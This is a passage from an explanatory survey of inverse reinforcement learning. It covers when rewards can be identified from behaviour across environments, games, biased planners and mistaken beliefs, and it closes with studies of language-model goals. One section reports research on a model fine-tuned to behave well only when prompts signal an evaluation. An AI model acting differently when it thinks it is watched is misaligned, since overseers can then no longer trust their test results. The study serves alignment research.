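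With 1,000 states, it takes about 10 environments to find the best state, about 10 to find the worst, and another 7 to locate every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. Gambles between the best and worst states can locate the reward of the third state M, which the margin rule could not distinguish from L. If R is the best state and L the worst, and the agent prefers M to an even gamble between them, then M is worth at least 0.5. The next gamble could offer R with probability 0.75 and L with probability 0.25.

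Few observers have this much control. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh let the observer only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of generating mazes at random. The average was at least 5 for every method that used a single maze.

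*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to noisily optimal agents and finite data. The observer has a fixed list of environments, such as a robot arm with several possible loads, and aims to use few demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the method computes how strongly behaviour would respond to a change in each combination of weights. It then requests the next demonstration from the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations that the data so far leave most uncertain. In the two-state world, it would choose the environment with swapped controls over the one with a control that occasionally fails.

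This sensitivity depends on the unknown reward, so the method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. After that, the loss from using the inferred reward in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds, however long the list is. The bound on the length of the initial phase grows with the number of environments, but a much shorter phase worked well in the experiments. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors there to learn an equally transferable reward.

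Many observers have demonstrations from only one environment but need a policy for another. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity in the reward with a normalisation, such as a known reward for not treating a patient, and study the estimation error that remains. Their method estimates the reward and the values in the new environment together instead of one after the other, which can reduce estimation error but cannot correct a wrong normalisation. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with scarce demonstrations, it cut the average squared error in the new values from 83 to 7, but the resulting policy's shortfall from the optimum fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

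### Changed laws and changed rivals

In a game, the conditions can change through the transition law or through the other players' policies. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that for a payoff that may depend on everyone's actions, these two changes remove different ambiguities and neither can replace the other. This is true even though a new opponent, like a new transition law, changes where a player's actions lead.

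The analysis concerns one player in a Markov game with M states and B possible combinations of rival actions. The player's choices are noisy, and the observer knows the discount factor γ and the distribution of taste shocks. Shaping again makes the payoff ambiguous. For any function h of the state, adding h(s) − γh(next state) to the payoff, averaged over the next states that the players' joint action can lead to, leaves the player's behavior unchanged. These terms cancel along every path whatever the rivals do, so changing the rivals' policies cannot reveal them. If the payoffs are unrestricted, the observer must also see play under a second transition law to rule out these terms.

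The other ambiguity comes from averaging over the other players' actions. Suppose two hunters hunt repeatedly in two valleys, L and R, and their actions affect which valley they hunt in next. One hunter receives an extra reward of 2 whenever the partner plays Hare in L or Stag in R, and 2 less otherwise. This bonus doesn't depend on the hunter's own action, so it can change the hunter's behaviour only by making one valley more attractive than the other.

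| Partner's policy | Hare in L | Hare in R | Average bonus in L | Average bonus in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 25% | 75% | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | −1 | 1 |

Under the first two policies, the average bonus is the same in both valleys, so the hunter behaves as if there were no bonus, whatever the transition law. Under the third policy, R becomes more attractive, and the observer can detect the bonus.

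The same reasoning gives the number of policies needed. A payoff that ignores the player's own action consists of MB numbers. It stays hidden under one rival policy if its average is equal in all M states, which imposes M − 1 equations. After E policies, at least MB − (M − 1)E dimensions of such payoffs remain hidden. Only the constant payoff is unavoidable, so the observer needs at least

E = ⌈(MB − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

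rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two states and two rival actions this is three, as in the example. Liu and Lin prove that two transition laws and this many policies are also enough if they are suitably chosen. A one-shot game has only one state, so a bonus that depends only on the partner's action can never influence where the player goes next. This is why no record of one-shot play could reveal the hunters' bonus of 5.

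The number of policies needed becomes impractical when there are many rivals. Ten rivals who each either enter a market or stay out have 1,024 joint actions, so unrestricted payoffs require at least 1,025 policies. If each rival's entry simply adds its own amount to the player's payoff, 12 policies can be enough, provided there are at least 11 states. With such a restriction, a single transition law may also be enough, because most shaping terms violate it.

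### Why small differences reveal so little

Liu and Lin's count still holds if the rival policies are almost identical. Suppose the partner's third policy plays Hare 49.9% of the time in both valleys, almost the same as the first. The bonus then makes R better than L by only 0.008 per step, instead of 2. The observer can still identify the bonus in principle, but measuring a signal 250 times weaker with the same relative precision takes about 62,500 times as much data.

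The problem is worse for payoffs that depend on several rivals jointly. Let η be the largest distance of the rivals' observed policies from a common baseline. The weakest identifiable signal shrinks at least in proportion to η if a payoff depends on one rival's action, and at least in proportion to η² if it depends on whether two rivals act together. That signal shrinks faster because the rivals randomise independently and it appears only when both change their behaviour. Cutting the variation to a tenth therefore multiplies the data needed by at least about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Adding transition laws or more policies within the same narrow range cannot improve these rates.

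Liu and Lin looked for this problem in US data on airline routes from 2016 to 2019. They asked what could be learned from the data about how Southwest's presence affects American Airlines' payoffs. The data cover 241 routes between large cities, with 2,204 quarterly observations. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its behaviour hardly varied. They divided the observations into six groups by period and distance, and treated the differences in Southwest's behaviour between groups as changes of policy.

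The rank was 42 out of 48, so the data formally identified some of the payoff differences that depend on Southwest. Even for the difference that the data should measure best, the 95% confidence interval was 52.7 logits wide. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of an action. American's observed behaviour varied over a range of only 8.9 logits, a factor of about 7,000 in the odds. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 logits would take very roughly 35 times as much information. The data were also consistent with Southwest having no direct effect on American's payoffs.

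This is a poor result for a market with such good records, and many published estimates of competition probably rely heavily on the assumed form of the payoffs. Liu and Lin suggest that, before estimating any payoffs, researchers compare the spread of the rivals' policies with the spread that sampling noise alone would produce. In three of the five ways they grouped the airline data, the observed spread was no larger than noise could explain.

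### Private reward or concern for others

Changing an agent's partners can also help separate what it wants for itself from what it wants for them. Suppose Ann and Bob can both influence the state of the world they share. Bob likes outcome R, and Ann helps bring it about. She may like R herself, or she may care about Bob. If she then works with Carl, who likes outcome L, and still steers towards R, she probably likes R herself. If she steers towards L, concern for her partner better explains her behaviour.

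Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a model. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' rewards),

where rᵢ is its private reward and λᵢ its level of altruism (here λᵢ is a weight, unlike the noise level λ). At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it values the others' average as much as its own reward, and below 0 it wants to harm them. Each private reward depends only on the state and on that agent's own action. In this restricted case, a new partner does work like a new transition law, and Villin and Dimitrakakis can use the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. They prove that if each agent appears in two groups and the condition holds for every such pair, the observer can recover the altruism levels exactly and the private rewards up to a constant.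 One more agent than the group size is enough to form the groups.

They tested this on random games with three players drawn from four agents, keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when trained on all four possible groups and 0.352 when trained on only one, on a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1. They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time, and used the inferred private rewards to build an artificial partner with an adjustable level of altruism. When the method was trained on all the pairs, the partner helped its colleague almost as well as one built from the true rewards. When a competing method was trained on one pair, raising the partner's level of altruism sometimes left its colleague worse off.

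The theory assumes that a game has only one quantal response equilibrium, but some games, such as the stag hunt, have several. The method that did best avoids computing an equilibrium and checks only whether each agent responds sensibly to the others. A subtler problem is that measuring altruism means comparing one person's rewards with another's, which requires a common scale. The theory gets this scale by assuming that all agents are equally noisy. If Bob is selfish and twice as noisy as Ann, his inferred rewards will be half their true size, and Ann will appear to care about him twice as much as she does.

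### If the reward changes too

All these methods assume that the reward stays the same while the conditions change. If the reward does change, the equations for the two conditions may have no common solution, which reveals the change. But this check can miss changes that matter.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world at first wants to be in R, so it presses "move" in L 80% of the time. By the time someone swaps the controls, it enjoys pressing the familiar buttons and no longer cares which state it is in. It still presses "move" in L 80% of the time, although this now leaves it there. The equations fit perfectly, and the observer concludes that the agent never cared about R. This mistake is realistic because habits form in much this way.

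The assumption also depends on how the observer names the actions, as the centroid did. If the observer names them "go to L" and "go to R", the swap leaves the transition law unchanged, but it changes the reward for "go to R" when the agent likes particular buttons. Before treating two situations as different environments with the same reward, the observer has to decide which features of an action the agent cares about, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

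When the data come from different people or firms, the observer assumes that they all have the same reward. Liu and Lin point out that groups of markets may differ in which types of firm they contain. Average behaviour then differs between groups even if each type behaves the same way everywhere, and an observer may mistake this for useful variation in policy. In the airline data, the groups differed in fuel prices and in the mix of routes, so the intervals are probably too narrow. People also choose their surroundings, so a difference between city and country drivers may reflect who chooses to live where more than how one kind of driver adapts.

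For altruism, the equivalent assumption is that people care equally about all their partners. Someone who is kind to friends and indifferent to strangers has a different reward in each group, so moving them between groups changes the reward the observer is trying to hold fixed. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know one another's private rewards. Ann may ignore Carl's wishes because she doesn't know them yet, and an observer who makes this assumption would mistake her ignorance for selfishness.

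## When the observer's model of the agents is wrong

An observer who mistakes Ann's ignorance for selfishness has accurate data but the wrong behavioural model. Every inference so far has depended on a behavioural model, and no one fits such a model exactly, because people procrastinate, misjudge risks and hold false beliefs. The observer could try to learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour, but that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

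### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which can be any function from rewards to policies. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

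Every reward belongs to some such pair, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward is. In the two-state world, each pair below would make the agent move from L to R and stay there.

| Planner | Reward | What is good for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | Place reward | Being in R |
| Minimises the discounted total | Place reward times −1 | Being in L |
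| Picks the highest immediate reward | Action reward | Pressing its usual buttons |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | Action reward times −1 | Pressing the other buttons |
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows degenerate, since they only restate the policy in another form.

Changing the environment doesn't help here, although it helped an observer who knew how the agent plans. Suppose the controls in L are swapped and the agent now presses "stay" to get to R. We can treat the position of the controls as part of the state, and the action reward then includes a reward for pressing "stay" after the swap. The other pairs extend in the same way.

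A helper who knows nothing about the planner has no safe choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Given the policy, another short program builds any of the degenerate pairs. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

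K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that do not depend on the agent. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can also reverse the sign of both planner and reward, so an agent that pursues a goal well is about as simple as one that pursues the opposite goal perversely.

The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, but only if they already knew that pair.

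Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so an observer who prefers simpler pairs would reject it. A full account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, though that disagreement could equally mean that there is no single true pair to find. The case against simplicity holds even if the true pair is not especially complex, because the sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

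A better objection is that K measures only a program's total length, not its structure. The shortest program for a person's policy may well run a realistic planner on a realistic reward. The planner that ignores its reward would then contain that realistic planner and reward in its own code, and an observer with the code might be able to find them. Other measures of complexity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time still allows the agent with no reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as an agent with no reward in half the states and an action reward in the rest.

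### Assumptions and evidence from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what other evidence could add. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. An observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represent each.

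In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This works because we already assume a great deal about people. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Some are very weak, such as the assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, which is enough to rule out the perverse planners. So the theorem is a strong objection to learning rewards without assumptions, but a much weaker one to learning them with modest assumptions that nearly everyone accepts.

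### Learning biases across tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two sets of modest assumptions. Both sets assume that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. One set adds that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks, and the other adds that the agent is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

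The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal, and others overvalued immediate rewards, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. There was also a noisy version of each. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a planner would earn by using the inferred reward.

| Observer's approach | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
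|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume noisy optimality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn biases, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn biases, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume optimality, with exact planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Without the optimal starting point, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet that version was the best at predicting actions in new grids with the same rewards. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while no other version exceeded 64%. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The planner and the reward together fitted the behaviour well, but the network had separated one from the other incorrectly.

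Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of the neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning did better than learning the biases, even when it wrongly assumed optimality. With most of the noisy demonstrators, exact planning did far worse. The demonstrators were also all simulated, and each had the same bias in every task, whereas people's biases probably differ between tasks.

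### Harmless and harmful errors

For the standard behavioural models, Skalse and Abate work out which of the observer's modelling errors do damage. They check whether the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies.

A wrong noise level is harmless by this standard because, apart from shaping, it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The model used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*), tolerates larger errors. The observer still infers the right optimal policies if the agent takes the best actions more often than the others, even if it is more careful in some states than in others, but the ranking of the remaining policies may be wrong. The assumption of exact optimality, by contrast, tolerates no error.

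Errors in the discount factor can do much more harm. Suppose the agent in the two-state world has the place reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.91. The observed policy is optimal under the place reward at 0.91 too, and so it is under every shaped version of the place reward. Shaping with h(L) = 100 and h(R) = 0 gives these rewards:

| | Stay | Move |
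|---|---|---|
| **In L** | −9 | −100 |
| **In R** | 1 | 92 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, an agent with these rewards goes to R and stays there. With the true discount factor of 0.9, it goes to L and stays there. From L, staying for ever is worth −90, while moving to R and staying there is worth −100 + 9 = −91. From R, moving to L and staying there is worth 92 − 81 = 11, while staying in R is worth 10. The shaping terms no longer cancel, because the error of 0.01 in the discount factor leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 100 = 1 for each step that ends in L.

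Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error can have this effect whenever actions affect where the agent goes, because h can be as large as necessary. They prove the same for errors in the transition law. In the example, if the observer believes that "move" always works when it fails one time in a hundred, an h(L) of about 1,000 is enough.

These are worst cases, and they depend on which reward the observer picks. Few observers would explain a simple preference for R by rewards of −100 and 92. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and the agent takes its preferred action 80% of the time, the estimate of r(R) − r(L) changes only from 1.54 to 1.52. The error is harmless if the observer plans in the same world with the same wrong discount factor, because the observed policy is optimal there. The risk is greatest when a normalisation allows large shaping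 terms and someone uses the reward with different parameters.

If the reward may depend on the next state, an error in the transition law can do harm even without shaping. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that steps right lands directly to the right or on either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward might give 1 for all three squares, and another −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an observer can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. On a grid without slipping, stepping right gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

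They also show that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. This matters less in practice because their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all policies, and such agents lose little when an observer infers the wrong reward.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

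All these calculations use the true transition law, but agents act on their beliefs. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night and that deleting the draft would help.

If B(s′|s,a) is the probability the agent assigns to each next state, the rewards that fit a noisily optimal agent are

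r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ B(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This gives a reward for every possible belief, so behaviour alone can't rule out any belief. Suppose an agent in L never presses "move". It may prefer L, or it may want to be in R and believe that the control is broken. In the second case it never discovers its mistake, because it never tries the control. The two explanations call for different kinds of help. The easiest way to distinguish them is to show the agent that the control works and see whether it leaves.

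An agent's bias can help an observer who knows about it infer the agent's reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent heads for the larger one.

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. It has learnt exactly how each treatment affects the patients it sees, 40% of whom have healthy blood pressure under either treatment. The first treatment cures all of this group and the second cures half. Over all patients, the first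 cures 60% and the second 40%, so the system prefers the first.

Suppose a new drug now gives every patient healthy blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% will respond to either treatment once they take the drug. The first treatment might cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and the second anywhere from 20% to 80%. The system may therefore estimate that the first is anywhere from 80 percentage points better to 40 points worse, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

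Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits can't be narrowed without more information, such as observations from other environments or knowledge of what causes what. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. The limits also widen if the observer is unsure of the system's goal. If the system's own measure of health agrees with the recorded one at least 90% of the time when the record is good, the first treatment's perceived advantage can be anywhere from −64 to 82 points.

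### Mistaken beliefs about other players

In a game, players can also be wrong about one another. In the stag hunt with λ = 1, an observer who sees a hunter play Stag 94% of the time knows that

b g_S − (1 − b) g_H = 2.76,

where b is the probability the hunter assigns to the partner playing Stag, and g_S and g_H are the gains from matching the partner on Stag and on Hare. If b equals the partner's true frequency of 0.94 and g_H is 1, then g_S is 3. If the hunter believes that the partner plays Stag only 75% of the time, g_S is 4. Assuming equilibrium beliefs would make the hunter seem less keen on stags than they are.

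Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan showed in 2020 how to estimate beliefs and payoffs together. Their method can recover both exactly, whereas rationalisability, which also allows wrong beliefs, only widens the range of possible payoffs. The method requires a variable that affects the rival's behaviour but not the player's own payoffs, and the player's beliefs must be correct for at least two values of that variable.

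Suppose the partner can have a poor, fair or good bow. The quality of the bow changes how often the partner hunts stags, but not what our hunter gets from each outcome. The hunter's log odds of playing Stag are b(g_S + g_H) − g_H, which is linear in b.

| Partner's bow | Partner plays Stag | Hunter's log odds of Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 1.0 |
| Fair | 70% | 0.2 |
| Good | 90% | 2.6 |

If the hunter's beliefs about partners with poor and good bows are correct, the line has slope (2.6 − 1)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 4, which gives g_S = 3 and g_H = 1. With a fair bow, correct beliefs would give log odds of 1.8. The observed log odds of 0.2 imply that b is 0.3, so the hunter badly underestimates partners with fair bows. An observer who doesn't know which beliefs are correct can still see that the three points don't lie on a line, so at least one of the beliefs is wrong.

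Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied the method to the locations of McDonald's and Burger King restaurants in Britain. They assumed that each chain predicts its rival correctly in markets close to the rival's existing restaurants, and allowed mistakes elsewhere. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and assuming correct beliefs everywhere led to an underestimate of how much competition reduced profits. The finding depends on the assumption about nearby markets, which seems reasonable because firms have more experience of rivals there, but the choice data can't confirm it.

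### Agents who know that someone is watching

A person who wants an observer to understand them may act differently from someone acting alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then make 90 staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. The person can instead make one of each to signal that the preference is weak. The robot then makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

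This only works if the robot expects to be taught. A person who is teaching does best to choose one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed that the person was working alone would conclude from this choice that θ was exactly 0.5.

An agent may behave well only while someone is testing it. We can model this by including in the state whether the agent is being observed. The observer then has no data from the unobserved states, so the rewards there are effectively unconstrained, as they are for any state missing from the record. An agent that goes to R when observed may prefer L otherwise.

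Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that if a language model can respond to any sign that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well in those tests. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied one. This example shows that such models can exist but not how common they are. A model can behave this way without intending to deceive anyone, if it has learned the superficial features of a test too well. Making tests harder to recognise would reduce the problem, but a finite set of tests would still leave many situations untested. Santos-Grueiro recommends supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model.

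### Inferring the goals of language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square in a fully visible grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who hadn't read the instructions might infer that the model's reward included collecting keys. The model also made more mistakes in larger grids, which is better explained by limited ability than by a weaker preference for reaching the goal.

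Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help distinguish a mistaken belief about the grid from a different goal. But the researchers could train the classifiers because they knew the true layout, and nobody has comparable labels for a goal that developers did not intend.

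In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a training objective from behaviour. They trained language models with 135 to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before this training and one from after, and looked for a reward that scored the later output higher. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

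On a 410-million-parameter model, the inferred reward ranked a random later output above a random earlier one 92% of the time, compared with 89% for a standard maximum entropy method. However, its distance from the true reward, ignoring scale and added constants, rose from 0.71 to 0.82. According to the paper's text, this version has the lowest error, but in the results table its error is one of the highest. The distance fell to 0.63 only when the method used true toxicity labels to find the failures, and an observer who doesn't know the objective wouldn't have those labels.

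The inferred rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues retrained an original model with them, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one. They also prove that requiring a larger margin on failures shrinks the feasible set. But the observer imposes this margin without new evidence about the model, so the smaller set may exclude the true reward. The test was easier than a real audit because each model had been trained for one known purpose and the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text.
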